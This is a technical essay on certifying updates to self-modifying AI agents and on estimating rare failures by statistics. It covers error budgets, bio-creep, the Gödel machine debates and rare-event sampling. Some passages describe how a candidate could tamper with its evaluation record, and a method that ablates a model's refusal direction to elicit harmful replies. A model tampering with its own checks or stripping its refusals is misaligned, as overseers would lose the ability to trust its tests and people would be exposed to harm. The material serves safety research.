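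The evidence must therefore show that the modified device meets its criteria and remains safe and effective. If the criteria cover only accuracy, a device can meet them while many of its decisions change outside the intended area, as happened with the medical update to Qwen. A maker could close this gap by adding a limit on leakage to the criteria.

The EU AI Act instead starts with the changes that require a new assessment. *Article 43*, which the European Commission reproduces online, requires a new conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) whenever a high-risk system is substantially modified. It makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release, whose changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128*, from the Act's preamble,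 adds that the initial assessment must have covered these changes, and describes continued learning as automatic adaptation. A successor that engineers fine-tune by hand every few months may therefore fall outside the exception, although an American plan could cover it.

Usama and Qadir read both sets of rules as presupposing evidence that an update changed only the behaviour the developer had declared would change. For the AI Act this is an inference, because the exception depends on what the provider determined and documented before release, and the article sets no test or tolerance for the system after it has learned.

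In 2026 the European Union amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, which changed another paragraph of Article 43 but not this exception. It also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A type of system already on the market by the relevant date can stay there without meeting the requirements as long as its design remains unchanged. If the design changes significantly after that date, the provider must meet all of them, including the conformity assessment.

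## Certifying a long series of modifications

Each certificate described so far covers one modification. A shop that updates its refund agent every week makes more than fifty modifications a year, and an agent that rewrites its own instructions may make many more. Such a series can go wrong in two ways even if every certificate is sound.

Tolerances add up. If each of a hundred updates may lose 0.1 percentage points against the version before it, the last version may be ten points worse than the first, even though all hundred certificates are true. The chance of certifying a harmful change also grows with the number of harmful changes tested. If each of twenty harmful proposals independently has a 5% chance of passing its test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

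### Bio-creep in medical software

Statisticians know the first problem from drug trials, where they call it bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be non-inferior to the last one approved, the approved drugs can gradually get worse. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, investigated whether the same could happen to medical software. The FDA had just proposed approving a protocol for changes once and then letting the maker release any change that passes it, an early form of the change control plans described above.

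Feng and colleagues simulated a diagnostic program judged by its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 points and at least one rose. In one simulation, every proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points from the version in use and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one proposal to the next. Each proposal was therefore acceptable, but any two in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

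When the protocol compared each proposal with the latest approved version, it let through about nine changes on average. Sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5%, more than the loss tolerated for a single change, and specificity fell almost as much. When the protocol compared each proposal with every previously approved version, it let through only about one change, and sensitivity ended at 77.8%.

Comparing with every approved version works because a program within 5 points of all of them is within 5 points of the best, however long the series. As with the joint test on slices, the rule doesn't require a stricter error probability for each comparison.

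### The latest version or the original

A simpler remedy is to compare every proposal only with the original version. This also prevented the decline in the first simulation, but it gave poor results in a second one. In that simulation, the proposals improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the average sensitivity at the end of each simulation.

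| Each proposal compared with | Steadily declining proposals | Improving, then alternating proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the first version stays) | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the second simulation, about 42 changes, both good and bad, passed the comparison with the original, because the first version had a sensitivity of only 69.7% and almost any change was acceptable by that standard. Comparing with a fixed original keeps performance from falling below its starting level, but later improvements can still be lost.

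Comparing with every approved version did well in both simulations, but it can delay good updates. In another simulation, each proposal improved both measures by 4 points over the latest approved version. Average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% with this rule and 77.1% when the protocol compared only with the latest approved version. Part of the difference came from the stricter error limits that Feng and colleagues imposed along with the rule. The rule also depends on the versions keeping roughly the same ranking over time. When the ranking kept changing, the approved program ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, whereas keeping the first version would have given 77.3%.

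The shop would also have to keep its old refund agents running and give them the new test requests. Pairing the runs helps less in these comparisons, because many updates separate an old agent from the new one, so they disagree more often, which increases the standard error.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) combines the two kinds of comparison. The successor must beat the current version by a set amount on at least one declared goal, and it must be non-inferior to a fixed reference version on each protected ability. The developer may replace an outdated reference after a "bridge test", which limits how much worse the new reference can be than the old one. Losses then accumulate only when the reference changes. If the shop made a hundred updates and replaced its reference three times, with a tolerance of 0.1 points for every test,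 a protected ability could lose at most 0.4 points instead of ten. Lonkar has tried the scheme only in a statistical simulation, not on a real agent.

Absolute limits avoid this problem because the shop compares every successor's rate of unchecked payments with the same 0.1%. If every certificate in the series is true, the rate never rises above that limit. It can still do so if a certificate is false, so the shop also needs to limit errors across the whole series.

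### From proofs to an error budget

The Gödel machine, a self-rewriting program, avoids both problems by accepting only proven improvements. In Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), the program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its goal and what it knows of its environment. Before any rewrite, it must prove that making the rewrite now gives a higher expected utility than keeping its current code. If it kept that code, it would go on searching for other rewrites, so the proof also establishes that it would not do better by waiting.

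If the axioms are true, a bad rewrite can't pass by luck, and a thousand rewrites are as safe as one. But the machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove useful. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true statements have no proof from the axioms, and a real machine would also run out of time or memory before finding many of the proofs that exist.

The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues replaces the proof with a statistical test. The claim it certifies is much weaker: the candidate has a higher average score than the current version on a declared distribution of inputs. The 2026 revision of their paper sets out this procedure for each attempt:

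1. The system proposes changes and may screen them on development data.
2. It picks one candidate and freezes it, along with the current version, the scoring rule and the test.
3. It gives the attempt a number, k, and sets aside an error allowance δ_k before it sees any results.
4. It runs both versions on freshly drawn inputs and adopts the candidate only if the test passes at level δ_k.
5. It records the allowance as spent, even if the candidate fails or the attempt breaks off.

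The evaluator, the test data and the record of allowances belong to the protected layer described earlier, which no candidate can alter. If a candidate could alter the record, it could restart the count at 1 and use the first allowance again.

The allowances must add up to no more than δ, the error probability for the whole series. A developer who plans exactly twenty attempts can give each one δ/20. For a series of unknown length, one possible choice is

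δ_k = δ / [k(k + 1)].

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel, and the sum of δ/[k(k + 1)] over all k is exactly δ. With δ = 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%.

The theorem states that the probability of ever adopting a candidate that is no improvement is then at most δ. Let H_k be the event that candidate k is no better than the version it would replace, and A_k the event that the system adopts it. The test must satisfy one condition: given everything that happened before attempt k, a candidate that is no improvement passes with probability at most δ_k. The probability that H_k and A_k both occur is then at most the average of δ_k, so

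P(at least one false adoption) ≤ Σ P(H_k and A_k) ≤ average of Σ δ_k ≤ δ.

The first inequality holds because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The attempts don't have to be independent, which matters because a self-modifying system bases each proposal on the results of earlier ones. But the test data must be fresh, or the condition on the test would fail.

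The test accepts only improvements, so no tolerance adds up either. With probability at least 1 − δ, every adopted change raises the average score, as long as the scoring rule and the distribution of inputs stay the same. The shop, which needs only non-inferiority, could use the same error budget for its tests, but it would also need a fixed reference to prevent bio-creep.

In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute a guaranteed minimum gain before adopting each modification. Subject to a limit on the total probability of error, the final agent beats the first by at least the sum of these minimum gains.

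Wu and colleagues acknowledge that none of the statistics is new. They note that Feng and colleagues had already found a way to limit the probability of making even one bad approval over an unlimited series.

### The error budget in experiments

Wu and colleagues first tested the procedure on a program that approximates integrals. The program had seven settings, each using a different number of intervals, and a setting's score was the share of 36 integrals that it computed accurately enough. They could calculate every setting's true score, so they knew which adoptions were mistakes. They ran 2,000 series of 40 proposals under each of four policies.

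| Policy | Series with a false adoption | Final score | Paired evaluations per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt after a quick screening on eight tasks | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Test each candidate at 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Test with an error budget of 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Testing clearly beat screening alone but took almost nine times the resources. The budget brought no visible benefit over an ordinary 5% test for each candidate. Under a stricter accuracy standard, even screening alone led to no false adoptions, and all three policies that adopted changes reached the same final score.

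The budget did make a difference in a second experiment, where the effects of proposals were artificial and the observations noisy. Across four settings, 3.35–3.95% of series had a false adoption when each candidate faced a 5% test, against 0.15–0.20% with the budget. Nearly all of the false adoptions that the budget prevented were of changes with no effect. Even without the budget, harmful changes were adopted in at most one series in 2,000.

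The 5% tests accumulated far fewer errors than the 64% in the opening example, partly because the initial screening removed most of the useless candidates. In the settings where earlier adoptions did not influence later proposals, only about six useless candidates per series would reach the test. The betting test is also cautious. The system checked its wealth only three times, and a change with no effect would pass about 1% of the time rather than 5%. Neither reason guarantees a low error count, and a system that proposed thousands of changes would still accumulate errors.

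A third trial used a real neural network that recognises 100 kinds of objects. The first candidate came from further training at a lower learning rate. On 25,000 random draws from a pool of images, only the candidate was right 3,941 times and only the current network was right 954 times, so the system adopted the candidate. The next candidate had scored 0.4 points higher on development data, but it won 401 comparisons and lost 405 in the fresh test, so the system kept the current network. On a further set of held-out images, the rejected candidate was ahead by only 0.04 points. The trial shows that the procedure can run, but two attempts are too few to show how often it errs.

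### How shrinking allowances block useful changes

Smaller error allowances make good changes harder to adopt. Suppose the shop still requires every successor to complete a set number of runs without an unchecked payment, but now wants to keep the error probability for the whole series to 5%. The last column gives the chance that a good successor, with a failure probability of 0.01%, passes.

| Attempt | Error allowance | Clean runs required for p < 0.1% | Chance that the good successor passes |
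|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 3,688 | 69% |
| 10th | 0.045% | 7,693 | 46% |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 12,210 | 29% |

The number of runs grows slowly as the allowance shrinks, because it depends on the allowance's logarithm. A shop that can do still more runs could permit a few failures and so accept most good successors. The budget makes good successors hardest to accept when the number of runs per attempt can't grow. Wu and colleagues calculated the effect for an improvement that wins 55% of comparisons, with at most 512 comparisons per attempt. Their test accepts the improvement 28.7% of the time at a constant 5% level, but only 4.6% of the time at the tenth attempt's allowance. Even the best possible test would accept it only 14.6% of the time at that allowance.

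In their second experiment, this caution did more harm than good when the largest possible improvement was about this size. The system adopted 0.32 useful changes per series with the budget and 1.30 without it, and the budget cut the total gain to about a quarter of what it was without one. When the largest possible improvement was two and a half times as big, the budget reduced the total gain by about 4%.

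The size of the improvement usually matters more than the allowance. For a simple test with a fixed sample, Wu and colleagues show that

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/δ_k) + √ln(1/β))²

comparisons are enough to accept a true gain of μ with probability at least 1 − β. For β = 20%, moving from the first attempt to the hundredth slightly more than doubles this number, while halving the gain quadruples it. A system that has already made its easy improvements therefore needs larger and larger tests to certify the small ones that remain.

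Cai and colleagues show that an acceptance rule can also set a ceiling on performance. One of their rules allows a limited average change in results on the tasks the agent already handles, and counts the full allowance as a possible loss. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of tasks and the allowance is 5 points. The possible loss is then 4.75 points overall, and the agent can gain at most 5 points. If another point is subtracted for evaluation error, no change can pass, even one that would fix every remaining failure. They therefore propose a second rule, which uses each candidate's measured losses and can certify some improvements above this ceiling.

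Wu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a system with a fixed error budget and a limit on the evidence per attempt will adopt only finitely many changes, however long it runs. The proof gives no useful estimate of when the system will stop adopting changes. For 512 comparisons per attempt, its upper bound on the expected number of adopted changes is 5% of 2^512.

Developers can keep a series going by relaxing the guarantee. Feng and colleagues limit the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 within any window of about 15 rounds. The allowance used in a round becomes available again once that round leaves the window, so allowances never run out, but the expected number of bad approvals can reach about two over 150 rounds. In a variant of this policy, the developer also regains allowance by proving that a new version is superior. Feng and colleagues conclude that no policy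 of this kind can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years, with the automatic protocol handling changes in between.

### Acceptance tests for self-modifying agents

An agent that modifies itself can also change the conditions under which it is tested. For example, a new way of asking customers for information produces different conversations. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, adapts the Statistical Gödel Machine to agents that rewrite their own harness (the prompts, tools and control settings around a language model). The test runs both versions on the same tasks, computes a lower confidence bound on the gain, and subtracts a correction for how far the change shifts the results. The change is adopted if the remainder is above a small negative tolerance.

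Because each modified version is compared with the current one, losses within that tolerance could add up, as they did in the medical simulations. Sengupta also states that each statistical component has a published guarantee but the combination has not been proved safe, and that the agent may reject changes indefinitely. To apply the correction, developers need a limit on how strongly changes shift the data, which they may not know. Sengupta's live experiments on software repair omitted this test because it took too long, so they provide no evidence for or against it.

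*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that tests much less rigorously but has been through more practical trials. When an agent fails at a task, it writes itself a new rule. The harness then replays up to three earlier failures and up to two protected cases, in which the agent had done well on some measures. The rule becomes permanent if it improves the target score by at least 0.05 on one of the failures and lowers no measured score in any case by 0.05 or more.

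In 16 runs with recent GPT and Claude models, the replays led to 383 rejections. In 211 of them (55%), the rule improved the failure that had prompted it but made a protected case worse. A developer who checked only the original failure would have accepted all 211.

Some of those 211 rules may have been harmless. The agents behave randomly, and Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often repeating a replay would give the same verdict. If chance alone lowered some score by 0.05 in 10% of replays, a harmless rule would appear to cause damage in at least one of five cases 41% of the time. A check on two protected cases can also easily miss real damage. Agents with the harness completed more tasks than unmodified agents in all 16 comparisons, but the difference was statistically clear in only two.

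The harness also retests all accepted rules together on its stored cases, because rules that are harmless on their own can conflict. This can catch gradual decline that testing each rule separately would miss, but only in situations the stored cases contain.

An agent that keeps reusing the same data may also improve its validation score by repeatedly making its model more flexible, until the model can fit almost any pattern in a limited sample, including accidental ones. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* proves that general guarantees for learning from a limited sample still hold only if a single cap applies to the capacity (roughly, how complex a pattern a model can fit) of all the models the agent could reach. It therefore proposes requiring each change to improve the validation score by a minimum amount and keep the model's capacity within the cap.

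An error budget controls how often the system adopts changes that fail to improve the average score, but some changes that improve it also carry a small chance of disaster. Wu and colleagues state that their result does not bound catastrophic tail losses, meaning very large losses in rare cases. Suppose a successor raises the share of correct refunds from 98.9% to 99.4%, but once in a million requests it refunds every order in the shop's database. If the score only records whether each refund was correct, the successor's average is higher and adopting it counts as a correct decision. Certifying separately against the disaster would require showing that its probability is tiny for each modification, and whether sampling can show this is disputed.

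## Why rare failures escape sampling

Suppose a shop wants to certify that its refund agent will make the mistake of refunding every order in the database less than once in a million requests. The shop needs about three million test runs without that failure, and no analysis of ordinary runs can reduce that number by much.

### The zero-failure bound

The earlier rule of 3,000 clean runs for a tolerance of 0.1% extends to any tolerance ε. An agent whose failure probability is exactly ε passes n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − ε)^n, and a worse agent passes less often. The error probability is therefore at most δ if

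(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, which means n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε)).

With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the required number of runs n is 2.996/0.01005, which rounds up to 299. For small ε, −ln(1 − ε) is almost equal to ε, so n is close to 3/ε. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n clean runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/n.

| Tolerance | Clean runs, 95% confidence | Clean runs, 99.9% confidence | Chernoff–Hoeffding, 95% confidence |
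|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 688 | 18,445 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6,905 | 1.8 million |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 6.9 million | 1.8 × 10^12 |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 6.9 billion | 1.8 × 10^18 |

Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra runs, but a tolerance ten times as strict requires ten times as many clean runs. With the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, it requires a hundred times as many.

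Even three million runs can be impractical. They would take 42 years on one machine at the speed Blando and colleagues measured for a simulation with a small language model.

If the shop plans from the start to allow one failure, it needs about 4.7 million runs. But a developer who sees a disastrous failure will fix it, which creates a new agent with no test record. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) similarly note in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that redesigning a self-driving car after a fatal failure in testing could make the earlier data obsolete.

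### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a large provider runs three million tests without a failure and then serves ten million requests a day. The certificate allows a failure probability of just under one in a million, or almost ten failures a day. An agent that fails that often has only a 5% chance of passing the test, but better agents that still fail every day pass much more often. One that fails 2.3 times a day passes half the time, and one that fails once a day passes 74% of the time.

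To certify that it should expect less than one failure in N requests, a developer has to show that the failure rate p is below 1/N, which takes about 3N runs without a failure. The test must therefore be about three times as large as the deployment it covers. A shop that handles 10,000 requests a day and gets a new agent every week needs 210,000 test runs to cover 70,000 requests. If one failure would ruin the shop, and it wants to expect at most 0.01 failures a week, it needs 21 million test runs.

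### A limit for every test

A more sophisticated test might compare the wording of replies or the order of tool calls, and detect that the successor has changed before any failure occurs. Such tests also have a limit, which depends on the total variation distance d between the two systems' distributions of runs.

The proof uses an imaginary machine that produces runs in pairs, one for each system. The two distributions have a share 1 − d of their probability in common. With probability 1 − d, the machine draws a run from this common part and gives the same run to both systems. Otherwise it draws one run from what is left of each distribution. Each system's runs then have exactly the right distribution, yet all n pairs are identical with probability (1 − d)^n. When they are identical, the test has to give both systems the same verdict. So

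P(alarm if changed) − P(alarm if unchanged) ≤ 1 − (1 − d)^n ≤ nd.

If the test is allowed to raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time and miss a change at most 5% of the time, the left-hand side must be at least 90%. Then (1 − d)^n is at most 0.1, so n is at least about 2.3/d. The successor described earlier misbehaves on one request in ten million, so d is 10^−7 and any such test needs at least about 23 million runs.

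The proof holds even if the tester knows both distributions exactly and has unlimited computing power. Running the predecessor alongside doesn't help, because its runs look the same whether or not the successor has changed. Giving both systems the same requests doesn't help either, because each run includes its request and d already reflects how much the replies to that request differ. A tester can get around the limit only by using other information, such as the weights, or by drawing requests from a different distribution, as rare-event simulation does.

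Many changes take far more than 2.3/d runs to detect. If the predecessor approves 50% of claims at random and the successor approves 50.1%, d is 0.001 and the minimum is about 2,300 runs, but the tester needs about 2.7 million because no single approval looks unusual.

### Detecting that a rare failure has become more common

The zero-failure bound is also of little use when the predecessor fails occasionally. Suppose the predecessor fails once in a million runs, and the shop wants to know whether the successor fails twice as often. It runs each system the same number of times and expects μ failures from the predecessor. It then expects μ failures from the successor if the failure rate is unchanged, or 2μ if the rate has doubled.

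Counts of rare, independent failures follow almost exactly a Poisson distribution, and the square root of such a count has a standard deviation of about ½, whatever its mean. The tester can therefore subtract the square root of the predecessor's count from that of the successor's. The result has a standard deviation of about 0.707. Its average is close to 0 if the rates are equal and close to (√2 − 1)√μ if the successor's rate has doubled. For both error probabilities to be 5%, these averages must lie 2 × 1.645 standard deviations apart:

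(√2 − 1)√μ = 2 × 1.645 × 0.707, so μ ≈ 32.

So the shop needs about 32 million runs of each system. If the predecessor failed 32 times, the shop would flag the successor if it failed 47 times or more. Smaller increases are much harder to detect.

| Increase over one in a million | Expected predecessor failures | Runs of each system |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 32 | 32 million |
| Up by half | 107 | 107 million |
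| Up by a tenth | about 2,270 | 2.3 billion |

Certifying that the failure rate has not doubled takes even more runs if the predecessor's rate is unknown. Over equal numbers of runs, a successor that fails twice as often causes two-thirds of the failures on average, while one that fails equally often causes half. Telling these shares apart with a 5% chance of error in either direction takes close to 100 failures in total, or nearly 50 million runs of each system if the successor is no worse.

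The shop would need only 16 million runs of the successor to detect a doubling if it already knew the predecessor's failure rate exactly. Running both systems on the same requests can reduce the number further. In the best case, the successor fails on every request that the predecessor fails on, plus an equal number of new ones. In every pair of runs where only one system fails, that system is then the successor. Five such pairs are enough for an alarm, because if the systems were equally good, the successor would be the one that failed in all five only 3% of the time. About nine million pairs give a 95% chance of finding at least five.

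### Ultra-high reliability in safety engineering

Engineers who build aircraft control software faced this problem long before language models existed. They commonly aim for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years on a thousand computers running continuously.

Two papers from 1993 set out the argument, one by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA and the other by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, including Strigini, 2020) summarises the main conclusion that some systems must be so reliable that no feasible amount of failure-free operation could provide enough confidence on its own. Engineers call such requirements ultra-high reliability.

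Littlewood and Strigini also made the point in Bayesian terms. If all failure rates are equally plausible beforehand, a system that has run for t hours without failure will run for another s hours without failure with probability t/(t + s), which is one half when s = t. By the same formula, an agent with three million clean runs has a 23% chance of completing the next ten million without failure. A more favourable prior would give a higher figure.

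One way to claim a very low failure probability is to multiply several larger ones. Suppose the shop adds a filter to block unchecked payments. The agent attempts such a payment in one run in a thousand, and the filter misses one in a thousand of the unchecked payments that testers send through it. The shop can establish each figure with about 3,000 failure-free trials. If the two failures are independent, an unchecked payment gets through once in a million runs.

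But the same pasted order confirmation might fool both the agent and the filter. *the thousand percent solution* (2013) warns that testing whether two events are independent is as difficult as measuring the original probability. In the refund example, to show that the filter misses fewer than one in a thousand of the agent's own unchecked payments, the shop needs about 3,000 of those payments, which take three million runs to collect. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to software that combines several separately written versions of a program. They argued that experiments couldn't establish that the versions fail independently at the required level, and they found the other arguments for independence too weak.

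The best-known calculation of this kind concerns self-driving cars. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues report that American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing this with 95% confidence takes 275 million miles without a fatal event. This is again the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 × 10^−8 is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20% would require about 96 fatal events, which would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving.

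The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same risk, independently of the others, and that the car stays the same. Zhao and colleagues consider the first assumption a reasonable approximation in many cases, but note that manufacturers normally update their cars during testing. By 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, about 7% of the required distance, and no single version of its software had driven all those miles.

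Ordinary testing works well for loose targets but becomes difficult as they get stricter. Zhao, Robu and colleagues mention vehicles that inspect offshore rigs, where a suitable limit might be one failure in a thousand miles. Testers can establish that limit with about 3,000 failure-free miles. For cars on public roads, the requirement is 275 million miles. Strong prior evidence of safety can reduce it to 69 million, but a cautious analysis with only weak prior evidence raises it to 476 million.

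### The dispute over a probability of 10^−100

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied a related argument to AI systems that might rewrite themselves a billion times in a row. If each modification has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the system's goals, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. Keeping the total at 1% would require a probability of about 10^−11 for each modification, and so about 3 × 10^11 clean runs to certify each one.

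Yudkowsky concluded that statistical testing is unsuitable for modifications that could fail catastrophically. Something like mathematical proof might work better, at least for changes to code on a computer chip, which is a highly deterministic environment. As with the Gödel machine, the risk would then not grow with each modification, as long as the axioms are true.

Jacob Steinhardt objected in the comments that statistical methods can amount to proofs, for instance by showing that the probability of a failure existing is at most 10^−100. Yudkowsky asked how a test could show this for a general problem without 10^100 trials. Steinhardt replied that it depends on the guarantee, and that with far fewer samples he could show, with the same confidence, that the averages of two systems differ by at most 0.01.

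Steinhardt and Yudkowsky were both right, because Steinhardt's example has an error probability δ of 10^−100, while Yudkowsky wanted the failure probability p to be that small.

| Claim | Error probability | Runs required |
|---|---|---|
| The failure probability is below 1% | 10^−100 | 22,911, all clean |
| The estimated difference between two failure rates is accurate to 0.01 | 10^−100 | 4.6 million pairs |
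| The failure probability is below 10^−100 | 5% | 3 × 10^100, all clean |

The first two claims can be checked with a practical number of runs, but they don't address Yudkowsky's concern. A successor whose average differs from its predecessor's by 0.01 could cause a disaster in one run in a hundred.

Steinhardt also argued that most problems have structure that a statistical method can exploit. Yudkowsky accepted that this works in some mathematical cases, where every defective object has an independent 50% chance of revealing its defect in each trial. After 333 clean trials, the chance of having missed a defect is below 10^−100.

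Some programs have even more helpful structure, which lets sampling certify that the successor behaves exactly as its predecessor. Suppose that both compute polynomials of degree at most 1,000, with arithmetic modulo a prime near 2^61. Two different polynomials can agree on at most 1,000 of the roughly 2.3 × 10^18 possible inputs, so if the programs differ at all, they differ on almost every input. The chance that two different programs would agree on seven random inputs is below 10^−100. There is no such guarantee for a fine-tuned language model, since its behaviour can change on one rare kind of request and stay the same on the rest.

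Steinhardt added that proofs would also fail on a completely unstructured problem. This is a fair objection to expecting to prove much about today's neural networks. But the structure that makes a proof possible may not show up in sampled runs. If a program contains the instruction "if the order number is 8,123,456,789, pay without checking", anyone who reads the code can find it, while a tester who draws ten-digit order numbers at random will almost certainly miss it.

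Proofs are also difficult to use when a system has to approve a successor that reasons as it does. According to LessWrong's entry *Tiling Agents*, a system of logic could trust its successors by proving that their conclusions will be true. But Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

The participants also disagreed about whether small risks must add up to a large one over many modifications. One pointed out that if the chance of failure is 1% for the first modification, 0.1% for the second, 0.01% for the third and so on, the total stays below 2%. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument needs a reason why the chance would fall so quickly. Steinhardt proposed using a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present one. Another participant worked out an example with a measure of quality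 between 0 and 1, where 0 means permanent ruin. If the quality never falls on average, the chance of avoiding ruin forever is at least the present quality. The participant acknowledged that this mostly restates the goal, since it doesn't explain how to keep the quality from falling.

The betting tests described earlier use the same mathematics, but they limit mistaken adoptions, not the probability of disaster in a successor that passes.

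Yudkowsky said he would accept a figure of 10^−100 from any statistical method whose assumptions are true, but he doubted that anyone could be sure of the assumptions. Almost any doubt outweighs a calculated risk this small. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the program checking the runs has a fault, a calculated failure probability of 10^−100 means very little. Another participant noted that proofs have the same problem, because a computer checking a proof can malfunction with a probability far above 10^−100.

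Yudkowsky also observed that the test inputs would have to follow the same distribution as real ones, down to the hundredth decimal place. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is η, the failure probability in use can exceed the failure probability in the test by as much as η. If one real request in a billion is of a kind that the shop's simulator never produces, η is at least 10^−9, and no number of clean runs can certify a failure probability below one in a billion.

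## Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

Detecting a one-in-ten-million failure takes tens of millions of ordinary runs, however the tester analyses them. To use fewer, a tester can draw requests from a different distribution, copy runs partway through when they seem to be heading towards failure, or use the model's internal calculations. These methods can estimate a very small failure probability from a few thousand runs. But most of them don't limit the chance that the estimate is far too low, and a safety certificate requires that limit.

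### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws runs from a distribution in which failures are more common, then corrects the estimate for the difference. In the earlier example, 1% of requests contain a pasted order confirmation, and the refund agent skips the check on 2% of those, so its failure probability p is 0.02%. If the shop pastes a confirmation into half of its test requests, 1% of the runs fail. Confirmations are 50 times as common in the test as in use, so the shop counts each failure as one fiftieth of a failure and estimates p as 1%/50, or 0.02%.

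The general rule gives every run a weight. Let P(x) be the probability of run x in use and Q(x) its probability in the test, and let F(x) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it passes. The tester averages F(x) × P(x)/Q(x) over the test runs. The expected value of this average is

Σ Q(x) × F(x) × P(x)/Q(x) = Σ P(x) × F(x) = p.

Q cancels, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals p on average over repeated tests. This requires only that Q(x) be above zero for every failing run that can occur in use. The tester has to know the weight P(x)/Q(x), called the likelihood ratio. If the shop changes only the mix of requests, the probabilities of everything later in the run cancel too, so the weight depends only on the request.

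Sampling failures more often can cut the number of runs needed by a factor of more than 100,000. An estimate's relative error is its standard error divided by p. For n ordinary runs it is √((1 − p)/(np)), so a relative error of 10% takes 100(1 − p)/p runs, or about 10^8 at p = 10^−6. If a sampler instead makes a tenth of the runs fail and gives every failure the same weight, that weight must be 10^−6/0.1, or 10^−5. The estimate is then the share of failing runs times 10^−5, so it has the same relative error as an ordinary estimate of a failure probability of 0.1 from the same number of runs. A relative error of 10% therefore takes 100 × 0.9/0.1, or 900 runs.

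A perfect sampler would draw only failing runs, each in proportion to its probability in use. Every weight would then equal the failure probability p, so a single run would give p exactly. But the tester would already have to know all the failures to build that sampler.

### Failures that the sampler misses

The 900-run example assumes the tester knows which requests cause failures. Suppose p is 10^−6 as before, but only a tenth of the failures involve pasted confirmations. The rest occur when customers threaten legal action, a case the tester hasn't thought of. A tenth of the sampler's runs are failures involving pasted confirmations, and one in a million is a failure involving legal threats.

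In 900 runs, the tester will see about 90 failures, almost certainly all of the first kind. Each has a weight of 10^−7/0.1, or 10^−6, so the estimate is about 10^−7, with an apparent relative error of 10%. The true value is ten times as high, but the tester can't detect this from the results.

The estimate is still unbiased, because rare overestimates balance the underestimates. In about one test in 1,100, a failure with a legal threat turns up, and its weight of 0.9 raises the estimate to about 0.1%, a thousand times too high. But a shop that runs the test once will almost certainly get an underestimate that looks precise.

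### Rare harmful replies from chat models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate how likely a language model is to answer a particular harmful request if asked repeatedly. They tested five models, with up to about 14 billion parameters, on 313 such requests, and another model judged the replies. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token, but it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them when 10,000 replies to each were randomly sampled. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

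Angell and colleagues make an unsafe copy of the model under test to find such replies with fewer attempts. They compare the model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) on harmful and harmless requests. The difference gives a direction associated with refusing, which they partly remove from the copy's activations as it writes each reply. They then weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

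If the copy differs too much from the original, the weights vary widely and the estimate becomes unreliable. Angell and colleagues reduce the difference by blending the two models' token probabilities or by switching to the original after the first few tokens. They use trial replies to a tenth of the requests to choose the settings that produce the sampler closest to the perfect one.

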